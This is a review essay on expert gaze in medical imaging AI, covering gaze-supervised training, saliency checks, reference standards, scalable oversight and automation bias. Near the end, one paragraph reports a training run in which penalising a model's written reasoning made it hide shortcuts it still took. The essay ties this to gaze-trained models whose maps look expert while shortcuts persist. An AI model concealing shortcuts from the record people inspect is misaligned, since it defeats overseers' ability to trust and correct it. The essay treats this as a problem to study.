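Images can also contain information that experts do not use. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the radiologist's grade. Black patients in the study reported more pain than other patients, and radiologists' standard grades of osteoarthritis accounted for only 9% of that gap. The network's scores accounted for 43%, so the X-rays contained information about pain that the grades left out.

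The result does not establish where in the image this information lay. It could have been in the joint that radiologists examine, in a feature the grading scale ignores. Gaze supervision would then direct a model to the right place without indicating what to look for there. If the information lay elsewhere, a gaze penalty like the one Wang and colleagues used for grading knee X-rays would discourage the model from using it. Pierson and colleagues could find the information because their labels came from patients rather than radiologists.

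This is also the strongest argument against steering a model's attention too firmly. A gaze penalty meant to suppress shortcuts such as chest drains can also suppress useful signs that radiologists have not learned to recognise, because it treats both the same way. To tell them apart, developers need data on outcomes such as pain or later disease, as well as the shortcut tests described earlier.

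### Pooling readers and loosening the penalty

Pooling several readers helps when they miss different things. In the example above with ten difficult lesions, a majority vote missed about 11 of 100. Counting any lesion that at least one of the five readers reported would miss only about six, all of them difficult, but would also include every reader's false alarms. Pooling gaze by consensus, however, can increase misses. For example, the mitosis study's filter for stray fixations would usually discard a cell that only one person noticed.

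Developers can also supervise only part of a model's attention. A transformer usually has several attention heads, parallel units that each produce their own map, and a penalty could apply to only some of them. Another option is to reserve some of the target for places nobody looked at, much as PathStream reserves a little for every frame of a reading.

In the four-region example, spreading 20% of the target evenly changes it from 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 to 0.45, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.05. This lowers the divergence for the model that attends to the lesion from 0.51 to 0.33. Even with λ at 1, that divergence is less than the 0.41 the model gains in diagnosis, so training would now favour attending to the lesion. The remedy still requires the lesion to be labelled. If the report missed it, the diagnosis loss doesn't reward the model for attending to it.

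GazeWorld's completion network at least keeps unvisited patches in training, by predicting their contents from visited ones. But it learns what a region probably looks like given the rest of the chest, and an unexpected lesion is hard to predict from its surroundings. The method may therefore teach the model more about ordinary anatomy than about lesions that readers overlook.

### GazeLT and rare findings

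In *GazeLT*, Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to use gaze to improve the recognition of rare diseases. They argue that radiologists fixate on obvious abnormalities and also scan for minor ones, so different parts of a reading may carry information about different diseases. In one of their examples, attention moves from a partly collapsed lung, a common finding, to a hiatal hernia, a rare one.

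GazeLT divides each reading into four equal periods and makes two gaze maps for each period, one based on clusters of fixations and the other on all fixations. Two "teacher" networks learn to reproduce these maps from X-rays in EGD-CXR and REFLACX. Each teacher has four blocks, one for each period.

A "student" network then learns to classify diseases in much larger collections that need no gaze data. Its loss is

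L = L_LDAM + λ · L_BD

L_LDAM is a classification loss with a wider margin for rarer diseases. L_BD is the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σᵢ √(sᵢtᵢ), where sᵢ and tᵢ are the shares of total weight at location i in the student's and teachers' feature maps. It is zero when the maps match. If the teachers' weight is split 0.9 and 0.1 between two locations and the student's is split 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 0.11.

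The table gives accuracy on test sets balanced across diseases. Common diseases have more than 1,000 training images and rare ones fewer than 100.

| Method | NIH, common | NIH, medium | NIH, rare | MIMIC, common | MIMIC, medium | MIMIC, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.419 | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.503 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| LDAM loss alone | 0.410 | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.497 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
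| Retrained classifier (cRT) | 0.433 | 0.374 | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.306 | 0.367 |
| RadioTransformer (gaze) | 0.386 | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.493 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GazeLT | 0.404 | 0.411 | 0.417 | 0.480 | 0.278 | 0.489 |

GazeLT scored highest on rare diseases in both collections. Its strongest competitor on NIH, another variant of LDAM, scored 0.308. The rare-disease scores are all multiples of 1/120 on NIH and 1/90 on MIMIC, which implies that GazeLT led by 13 images on NIH and 11 on MIMIC. RadioTransformer, an earlier gaze-trained model from the same group, recognised almost no rare disease, so gaze supervision alone does not solve the problem.

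GazeLT's overall lead over cRT on MIMIC is smaller than it appears. The paper gives average accuracies of 0.418 for GazeLT and 0.387 for cRT, but the first figure averages over the 19 diagnostic categories and the second over the three groups in the table. Averaged over categories, cRT scores about 0.412. On a MIMIC test set with realistic disease frequencies, cRT is slightly ahead, 0.296 to 0.292. On the equivalent NIH set, GazeLT leads 0.315 to 0.294.

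It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from gaze. The paper reports neither a shuffled-gaze control nor a version whose teachers trained without gaze. Its most relevant comparison replaces the four windows with maps of the whole reading, which lowers average accuracy on NIH from 0.410 to 0.363. But using eight windows lowers accuracy on rare diseases to 0.275, below the best competitor's, and Bhattacharya and colleagues justify their choice of four with results from the same test set.

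GazeLT has one advantage in dealing with inherited misses. It does not tie fixations to dictated findings, so a lesion that a radiologist looks at late in the reading but never mentions can still influence the teachers. The gaze data do not help with lesions that nobody fixates on. The disease labels in both collections also come from radiologists' reports, so the tests cannot measure whether GazeLT finds abnormalities that the original readers missed.

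### Measuring whether misses are copied

It is reasonable to argue that a model can inherit experts' blind spots through gaze, given how the training losses work and what people miss. However, none of the gaze-training experiments described so far measures whether, or how much, a model copied its readers' misses. The miss rates reported for Gaze-X and its radiologists do not show whether both missed the same findings.

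Overall accuracy could hide the effect. Suppose readers miss 20 of 100 lesions. A model trained on images alone also misses 20, including five that the readers missed. After gaze training, it misses only 16, but the readers missed 12 of those. A reader and the model working together would now miss 12 lesions instead of five.

That matters because hospitals may want AI to catch what a reader overlooks. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends AI as a second reader partly because fatigue and distraction do not affect it, but the model may have learned from people who were tired. Researchers could test whether a model inherits experts' misses with PathoGaze1.0, because its slides have known diagnoses and its pathologists missed many of the small tumours. They could train the same network with and without those recordings, and count how many of the pathologists' misses each version repeats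 on new slides.

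## Checking models and readers against expert gaze

Researchers can also use expert gaze to check a finished model. If a pneumonia detector relies on the part of the lung that a radiologist examined, it may be detecting the disease rather than an accidental feature of the image. The same comparison can also check radiologists by helping software point out findings that their reports omit.

### Comparing two maps

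The check starts with a model attention map, which researchers often make with Grad-CAM for image classifiers. Grad-CAM, a generalisation of the class activation mapping described earlier, measures how much the score for a finding would rise if each of the network's last feature maps became slightly stronger. It then adds up the feature maps, weighted by those sensitivities, and sets negative values to zero. Researchers can correlate the resulting heat map with a gaze map, or measure how much the brightest areas of the two overlap. Radiologists differ in where they look, so the natural benchmark is the agreement between two experts.

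In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues ran this comparison on 91 chest X-rays that all five REFLACX radiologists had read. They scored each radiologist's gaze map against the average of the other four, then scored Grad-CAM maps from two networks the same way. As a baseline, they used a plain outline of the lungs and the space between them, which contains no information about disease.

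| Map compared with radiologists' gaze | Correlation | Corrected for centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Lung outline | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention layers | 0.343 | 0.029 |

Before correction, the lung outline matched the radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze did. The correction takes the average gaze over all the X-rays, fits it to the position of the patient's chest, and subtracts each map's correlation with it. This reversed the ranking of the two networks, and the better one then scored as well as the radiologists.

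The paper concludes that, once centre bias is removed, such maps can be as similar to radiologists' gaze as other radiologists' gaze is. This result is less impressive than it sounds. The table implies that a radiologist's map correlated at 0.632 with colleagues' gaze and about 0.604 with the average map, while the Grad-CAM map correlated at 0.343 and 0.314. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a corrected score of about 0.03 for both, even though the radiologist's map resembled colleagues' gaze far more closely. Random noise would score about zero on both correlations, so its corrected score would be only about 0.03 below the radiologists'.

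A second corrected measure separates radiologists from Grad-CAM maps better. It gives the probability that a map is brighter at a place the radiologists looked at on this X-ray than at a place they usually look. Radiologists scored 0.558 and the best Grad-CAM map 0.529, where 0.5 is chance. Because even the radiologists scored close to chance, the measure leaves little room to tell a good model from a poor one. On the 17 normal X-rays, the radiologists' corrected correlation was below zero, so each radiologist's gaze resembled the average pattern more than it resembled the other radiologists' gaze. Gaze is therefore a weak reference for auditing models on normal X-rays.

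The best Grad-CAM map weighted the maps for all 14 labels equally, including those for findings the model predicted to be absent, so it did not explain any particular answer. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that equal weighting worked because radiologists look for every abnormality, present or not.

### The effect of the task

Experts look at the same image differently when they are answering a different question. *Eyes Tell the Truth* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes GazeVal, a method for judging AI-generated medical images. Sixteen radiologists read 30 real chest X-rays and 30 that the RoentGen model generated from the text of reports. In the first session, they diagnosed the images without knowing that some were artificial. About ten days later, they viewed the same images and judged which were real.

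Individual radiologists correctly identified 86% of the real images as real and 74% of the generated ones as generated, and a vote among all 16 was right 96.7% of the time. The generated images still showed recognisable disease, as the radiologists' diagnoses matched the source reports for 59% of them, compared with 55% of the real images.

These results come from what the radiologists said, and their gaze added little. During diagnosis, their gaze covered 86% of the real images and 87% of the generated ones. The difference between tasks was clearer, with radiologists spending about 29 seconds diagnosing an image but only about 9 seconds deciding whether it was real.

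Wong and colleagues also report an IoU of 73% between the areas viewed in the two tasks, which they treat as low. But the areas covered about 86% and 76% of the image. The IoU of two areas that size can be at most 88%, and would be about 68% if their positions were unrelated. The 73% is therefore close to chance, and the viewing times are better evidence that the task matters. Checking a pneumothorax detector against gaze from a general reading means comparing a narrow task with a broad one.

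In the follow-up *GazeVaLM*, Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026) released the recordings and gave the same 60 images to six general-purpose AI models. The models told real from generated images with 50.0% to 71.7% accuracy, while radiologists averaged 80.1%. This tests the models' answers, not where they attended, and newer models have since replaced the six tested.

The follow-up also proposes pupil size as a sign that a radiologist perceives an image as real, because pupils were smaller for generated images even when radiologists hadn't been told about them. But pupils also shrink in brighter light, and they constricted almost equally in both tasks (by 18.2 and 18.5 of the tracker's units), which would make sense if the generated images were brighter.

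### Why a match is weak evidence

Even a saliency map that highlights the right place may be a poor guide to whether the model's answer is correct. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American centre, then tested both on images from that centre, another American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Each model made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about individual findings. Depending on the site and model, between 47% and 66% of the "yes" decisions were wrong.

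They measured how strongly each attention map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the map's weight inside the chest by the share of the image the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and holds 90% of the weight, the score is 1.5. At the training hospital, this score separated correct "yes" decisions from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer. The models' own confidence had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66.

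Adding the map score to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011, and it made the convolutional network's detector worse on the Vietnamese images. Concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Vietnam, so the detector treated them as a sign of error when it should have done the opposite.

The convolutional network's structure helps to explain the poor result. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the map's values add up to the score for the finding, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows where the evidence behind the score is located, so it doesn't provide an independent check on the answer. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does when the answer is right.

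The study used no gaze data, and checking whether a map falls on the chest is a much cruder test than comparing it with an expert's fixations. The models also did poorly on a finer test in the same paper, where the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline of the finding at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points placed by other radiologists.

A model can also be right while disagreeing with expert gaze. Pierson and colleagues' network detected information about knee pain that was missing from radiologists' grades, and some of it may lie where radiologists seldom look. In *Following the Diagnostic Trace* (2026), model-generated attention led to slightly more accurate chest X-ray diagnoses than radiologists' attention on two datasets (88.4% against 86.0%, and 92.4% against 91.3%). The paper's explanation is that radiologists occasionally fixate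 on suspicious places that contain no lesion.

Accuracy and agreement moved in opposite directions in *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to explain their reading of chest X-rays aloud while dragging a cursor over the areas they were considering. These traces are cheaper to collect than eye movements, but they record deliberate pointing, not gaze. The team trained one version of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, on the spoken explanations alone and another on the explanations and traces together.

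The traces raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.7% on 600 X-rays from two other collections. Most of the gain came from normal images, where accuracy rose from 55.7% to 71.0%, compared with 49.0% to 54.3% on abnormal images. With the traces, the average correlation between Grad-CAM maps and human traces fell from 0.083 to −0.004, so choosing between the two versions by their agreement with experts would have favored the less accurate one. The traces may have helped without making the model attend to the same places, or Grad-CAM may not capture how this kind of model uses an image.

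### Hiding a region and watching the answer

A stronger test is to change the image and check whether the model's answer changes. If a model reports an effusion because of fluid at the base of the left lung, covering that area should remove the finding from its answer, and covering an equally large area elsewhere should not. Expert gaze can help choose which area to cover, but the evidence comes from how the model responds.

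Sharma and colleagues blacked out the anatomical region relevant to each finding and counted how often models still reported it:

| Model | Hidden finding still reported |
|---|---|
| Trained on explanations and traces | 4% |
| Trained on explanations only | 6% |
| Original Qwen3-VL | 19.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5, a medical model | 47.4% |

MedGemma reported a pneumothorax in 75% of cases where the relevant region was hidden, so many of its answers evidently did not depend on that region, which an attention map could not have established. The difference between the two trained versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.46), so their low rates are due more to the explanations, or to fine-tuning in general, than to the traces.

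The test also seems to have used few cases. The rates for individual findings are all multiples of 10% for the two trained versions and mostly multiples of a seventh for MedGemma, which suggests about ten and seven cases per finding, respectively. A model that seldom reports anything would pass this test easily, so interpreting the rates requires knowing how often each model reported the same findings before masking. A black rectangle could also change the answer simply because it is unlike anything in an ordinary X-ray. Masking an irrelevant region of the same size would show whether it does.

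The team then withheld the entire image and asked the models to interpret it. All four described abnormalities every time, including the version that had done best in the masking test. Passing that test therefore does not guarantee that a model reports only what is in the image.

### Diagnosing from someone else's views

In pathology, researchers can test a model's choice of regions by giving those regions to a pathologist. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* for AdaptivePath, an AI agent that selects views of a slide at three magnifications and answers questions about them. Its navigation network learned from 6,352 tissue patches. Another model labelled each patch normal or abnormal, and six pathologists corrected the labels. Training rewarded the network when a new view made the patch easier to classify.

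In the test, pathologists answered a diagnostic question using only a sequence of images from a slide, without knowing how the images had been chosen. The images came from a pathologist's recorded route, AdaptivePath, an earlier agent called PathAgent, or randomly sampled tissue. Each source could supply the same number of regions.

| Source of the images | Pathologists' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A pathologist's route | 89.7% |
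| AdaptivePath | 82.9% |
| PathAgent | 50.9% |
| Random tissue | 34.3% |

When the pathologists saw AdaptivePath's images at only one magnification, their accuracy fell to between 62.3% and 69.7%. This supports combining magnifications, although the single-magnification sequences may also have contained fewer images.

The main paper leaves the details of the readers to a supplement, but we can estimate the size of the test from its percentages. All seven match whole multiples of 1/175 after rounding, which suggests 175 answers per condition, such as five readers answering 35 questions each. If so, readers gave 12 fewer correct answers with AdaptivePath's images than with the pathologist's, a difference that could be partly due to chance. They gave 56 more with AdaptivePath's images than with PathAgent's, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance.

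This is better evidence than overlap between routes, because two routes may share few regions and still each be enough for a diagnosis. The random condition also shows how well readers can do using general knowledge and guesswork.

The test does not show that AdaptivePath uses its views well. The agent itself correctly answered 60.8% of the full set of breast cancer questions, of which the test used a subset. The two figures cover different questions, but they suggest that AdaptivePath is better at finding evidence than at interpreting it.

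### Pointing out what a radiologist may have missed

Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Integration of AI and Human Expertise*, use gaze in a system that checks the radiologist. Their system, CoRaX, works after the reading is finished and takes the X-ray, the report and the gaze recording:

1. Software turns the report into a list of findings.
2. A classifier makes its own list from the X-ray alone.
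3. CoRaX treats anything on the classifier's list but missing from the report as a possible miss.
4. Another network uses the gaze recording to estimate when the radiologist was looking at the relevant area, and CoRaX points the radiologist back to it.

The classifier therefore detects the miss without gaze data, and gaze only helps to locate it. In contrast, the feedback that Kundel's group gave radiologists in 1990 used long dwell times themselves as the warning.

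The team had no collection of real misses to test CoRaX on, so they created artificial ones. They took 271 readings from EGD-CXR and REFLACX, containing 332 findings of five kinds, and deleted or negated some in the reports. They chose which findings to alter at random in one version and chose ones that the radiologist had described as uncertain in the other.

| | Random findings | Uncertain findings |
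|---|---|---|
| Removed from reports | 93 | 146 |
| Recovered by CoRaX | 71 (76%) | 115 (79%) |
| False suggestions | 9 | 10 |
| Average score for locating the finding | 63% | 58% |

The abstract reports that CoRaX corrected 21.3% and 34.6% of errors, but those are percentages of all 332 findings, including findings that were not removed to simulate errors. CoRaX corrected a much higher percentage of the simulated errors.

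The larger problem is that the radiologists had looked at, recognised and dictated these findings, and deleting the words afterwards leaves those fixations in the recording. After a real search error, the recording would contain no fixation on the lesion for CoRaX to use, and after a recognition error it might contain only a fraction of a second of gaze on it. The location scores are therefore weak evidence of where the system would point after a real miss. Removing uncertain findings comes closer to simulating a decision error, but these radiologists had still thought the findings worth mentioning.

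No radiologist responded to the suggestions either. Awasthi and colleagues instead counted a suggestion as accepted if the original report contained the finding, so if CoRaX had caught something the radiologist overlooked, it would have been scored as a false alarm. They describe 85.7% of interactions in the first version as satisfactory, but that figure appears to include 178 interactions, out of 240, in which CoRaX correctly made no suggestion. They acknowledge that simulated errors do not cover the variety of real ones, and leave testing with radiologists to future work.

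Another system, RADAR, looks for missed abnormalities using the X-ray and the radiologist's finished annotations. *Beyond the First Read* (2025) reports that RADAR found 78% of simulated misses, about the same share as CoRaX, though only 44% of its warnings were correct. The two systems were tested differently, so these figures don't show which is better. To find out what gaze adds, the CoRaX team could compare the regions identified from gaze with those identified from the classifier's own attention map.

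### When the check becomes a training target

A match with expert gaze is evidence that a model is sound only if sound models are more likely to match than unsound ones. Suppose half of all candidate models are sound, and 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones match expert gaze. A model that matches then has a 73% chance of being sound. If developers train every model to match, and 95% of each group does, a model that matches has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as before the check.

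Some developers still cite a model's match with expert gaze as support for the model, even though they trained it to produce that match. Lee and colleagues trained their vision-language model for chest X-rays to reproduce radiologists' inspection trajectories, and they cite its agreement with radiologists in support of using it under a clinician's supervision. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) describes CoGaze, which learns from gaze during pretraining, and presents the similarity between the model's heat maps and radiologists' as a sign of expert-like attention. Agreement on new images shows that a model has learned to predict where radiologists look, but not that its diagnoses depend on those places.

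A model's attention map can resemble a radiologist's gaze while the model still relies on a shortcut. In a transformer, the representation of each image patch contains information from other patches. A gaze penalty can therefore move the final attention weights onto the lung while the patches there still carry information about a chest drain elsewhere in the image, and the model would still be using the drain as a shortcut.

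In October 2026, Google reported a related problem with written reasoning in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. None of the gaze experiments described here shows a model hiding a shortcut in this way, and attention maps are a different kind of record from written reasoning. But in both cases, training can improve the record that people inspect without improving the behaviour behind it.

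Developers who train models on gaze therefore need to check them with something other than gaze, such as masking tests, images without the suspected shortcut, or diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. Alternatively, they can use gaze only for checking and not for training. AdaptivePath's navigation network was trained on labelled tissue, not on pathologists' routes, so comparing its choices with those routes is an independent test.

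## Supervising AI where only specialists can judge

Patients and most of the engineers who build medical AI systems cannot check whether a system has read a chest X-ray correctly. That takes a specialist, and specialists are scarce and often disagree. Thai and colleagues note that adding a second pathologist does little to make diagnoses more consistent. A model may also come to read images better than the specialists supervising it, and they would then mark some of its correct readings as errors.

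AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Most proposed methods break a hard question into easier ones that a person can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that these methods assume one person can judge every part correctly, although experts may disagree about some parts too. Medical imaging is a good place to study the problem because a biopsy or follow-up eventually settles many disagreements.

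### What each reference standard can reveal

Developers have to treat something as the truth when they train or score a model, and their choice limits which errors they can find.

| Reference standard | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | Where the model and that expert differ | The expert's own mistakes |
| Majority vote | Mistakes that a minority of readers make | Mistakes that most readers share |
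| Adjudication (experts discuss their disagreements) | Mistakes that one expert can point out to the others | Mistakes they all share, or that a persuasive expert talks the others into |
| Biopsy or molecular test | Wrong judgements about tissue that doctors sampled | Disease in tissue that nobody thought to sample |
| Later outcome | Disease that every reader missed | Unnecessary treatment, since nobody sees what would have happened without it |

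Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, recorded doctors' gaze while the doctors examined the bowel with a camera and AI software drew boxes around suspected growths. Two experts marked when growths were visible in the videos and settled disagreements by consensus. Boxes that appeared at other times counted as false alarms, even if they marked a growth that both experts had missed.

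A biopsy provides a check independent of the radiologist, but it still relies on human judgement because a pathologist usually reads it. Biopsy results can be used to correct a model trained on radiologists' reports, but a model that reads biopsies needs a different check, such as a molecular test or patient follow-up.

Gaze data takes little time to collect; for PEAN, pathologists produced it in a fraction of the time that outlining took. It is evidence of how a reader reached a judgement, but it doesn't establish that the judgement was right. Gaze alone can't distinguish a missed nodule from normal tissue that the reader looked at without comment, so it is most useful alongside one of the standards in the table.

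### Supervision by outcome: the Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used later outcomes to judge AI-supported breast screening. The trial, published in *The Lancet*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which screening had not detected and which were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

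Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not bring more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women), but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to rule out a 20% increase, and narrowly did so.

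The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, from which the number of cancers can be estimated. Screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed. AI-supported screening thus found about 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the additional cancers found with AI would probably not have surfaced during the follow-up. Some would have appeared at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are the better measure of benefit because sensitivity counts all of these additional detections as successes.

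Interval cancers are also slow and expensive to measure. At these rates, a trial would need about 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction. But interval cancers provide information that no panel of readers could have supplied at the time. Screening had cleared all of these women, so a reference standard based on the readers' own judgements would have counted every missed cancer as a correct negative.

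However, outcomes don't show why a cancer was missed. The software may have failed to mark it, the radiologist may have dismissed the mark, or the cancer may not have been visible. Gaze recordings could help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

### Supervising steps or answers

Developers can reward a model for its final answer or for the steps that lead to it. Rewarding only the answer can reinforce bad methods, because a model that reports a pneumothorax after recognising a chest drain gets the same reward as one that finds the edge of the collapsed lung. A process reward model scores each intermediate step, so it could in principle reward only the model that finds the lung edge. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for process reward models comes mainly from mathematics and programming. They work best when each step has a verifiable answer, which open-ended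 work often lacks.

A gaze recording shows the steps of an expert's visual search, but nobody has graded those steps. A fixation on the base of the left lung can't be marked valid or invalid the way a line of algebra can. Gaze supervision therefore teaches a model to imitate an expert's steps whether or not they helped. If a radiologist studies a nodule for three seconds and wrongly dismisses it, the recording still looks like a good example to imitate.

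AdaptivePath, the pathology agent from the previous section, comes closer to step supervision without using gaze, because its training rewarded informative views. Gaze could still help developers choose which steps a specialist should grade, such as examining the places where a reader looked longest without reporting anything.

### Sandwiching experiments

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposes a way to study oversight before models surpass every expert. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than specialists, so its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The non-specialists try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the specialists score the results at the end. Cotra's example was getting good health advice from the language model GPT-3.

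Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants could interact with the model only through chat, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 specialised exam questions, and another five answered 100 questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full. The researchers excluded one person from each group who did far better than the others without help. With the model's help, the rest scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

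Later work is less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that aided participants were less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This may be because they talked longer about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants succeeded partly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on everything else. That strategy stops working once the person has no knowledge that the model lacks.

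In the first experiment, 192 people questioned a model that was right 75% of the time. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Debate between two AI systems may work better than advice from one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while an AI adviser that argued for one answer left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate condition appears to have had about 92 judges, based on the percentages, which is too few to show that 57.6%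 is better than chance. Oversight may also get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

None of these experiments used medical images or recorded gaze. A strict sandwiching experiment could not train on expert gaze, since Cotra agreed with a commenter that no data from the experts should enter training. It could use gaze from non-experts. The mitosis study described earlier comes close to such an experiment because laypeople's gaze supplied the training labels, but no AI helped the laypeople.

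In a fuller experiment, medical students could judge a chest X-ray model's answers while seeing the evidence the model points to, and researchers could then score the students' verdicts against CT scans. If the students' gaze predicted the accuracy of their verdicts better than their stated confidence did, developers could use gaze to help decide which non-expert judgements to trust.

### How AI prompts change where readers look

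Two studies tracked radiologists' eyes as they read the same images with and without AI marks. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) used a commercial mammography system. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) prepared the boxes on chest X-rays themselves but told the radiologists that the boxes came from AI.

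| Change with AI marks | Mammograms, 12 radiologists | Chest X-rays, 3 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 to 5.4 s | 1.3 s longer |
| Share of breast or lung covered | 11.1% to 9.5% | 10.5 points higher |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | No significant change | 1.3 s shorter |
| Total reading time | No significant change | 4.9 s longer |

In both studies, readers spent longer on the lesion. Coverage of the rest of the image fell in one study and rose in the other, so AI marks do not always affect search in the same way. The chest X-ray results are weaker evidence because they cover only images with a correctly placed box. The radiologists also always read the images with boxes first, so they may have been faster and less thorough the second time because they already knew the images.

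On mammograms, AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The researchers describe the narrower search as more efficient, which is reasonable when the marks are right. They also noted that marks could steer radiologists' eyes and raise concerns about over-reliance, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

False marks also attract the eye. In Luo and colleagues' recordings of 42 live colonoscopies, doctors' eyes moved towards 533 of 817 false boxes (65.2%). The typical box was visible for about a quarter of a second but held the doctor's attention for 1.1 seconds. With nearly three false boxes a minute, doctors spent about two seconds of every minute on them. The live examinations had no comparison without AI, so some of those eye movements might have happened anyway.

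The reporting form can affect how long readers look at an image as much as the AI does. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight trainees and medical students reported the same 35 chest X-rays three times. They first typed free text, then filled in a blank template, then corrected a template that AI had already completed. The four least experienced readers looked at each X-ray for 28.4 seconds with free text, 16.5 seconds with the blank template and 8.8 seconds with the AI-completed template. The difference between the two templates was not statistically significant, and by the third session the readers had already seen every image twice.

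Accuracy did improve with the AI template. Readers' agreement with a vote of six radiologists rose from 0.60 with the blank template to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers' corrections made its answers worse by this standard. But the AI had learned from the same hospital's images and reports, so part of its advantage may come from having learned how local radiologists grade findings.

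### Whether gaze shows that a reader checked

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of diagnostic AI. Oversight can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

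A hospital might hope to use eye tracking to prove that its radiologists check the AI's answers. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 clinically trained people whether chest X-rays showed an effusion, and gave them wrong AI advice on six of 24 images. Half the participants could open a card identifying which part of the X-ray to inspect.

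| When the AI advice was wrong | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze switches between advice and X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.3 s | 5.1 s |
| Wrong advice accepted | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |

Participants without the card looked back and forth six times, spent more than four seconds on the X-ray, and still accepted the wrong advice almost half the time. The card changed participants' gaze more clearly than their answers, since acceptance differed by nine trials out of 168. The last row is also hard to interpret because a "recorded check" meant zooming in or opening the card, and only one group had a card to open. Without the card, about two thirds of correct rejections involved no recorded check. Han and colleagues caution that gaze does not directly demonstrate verification.

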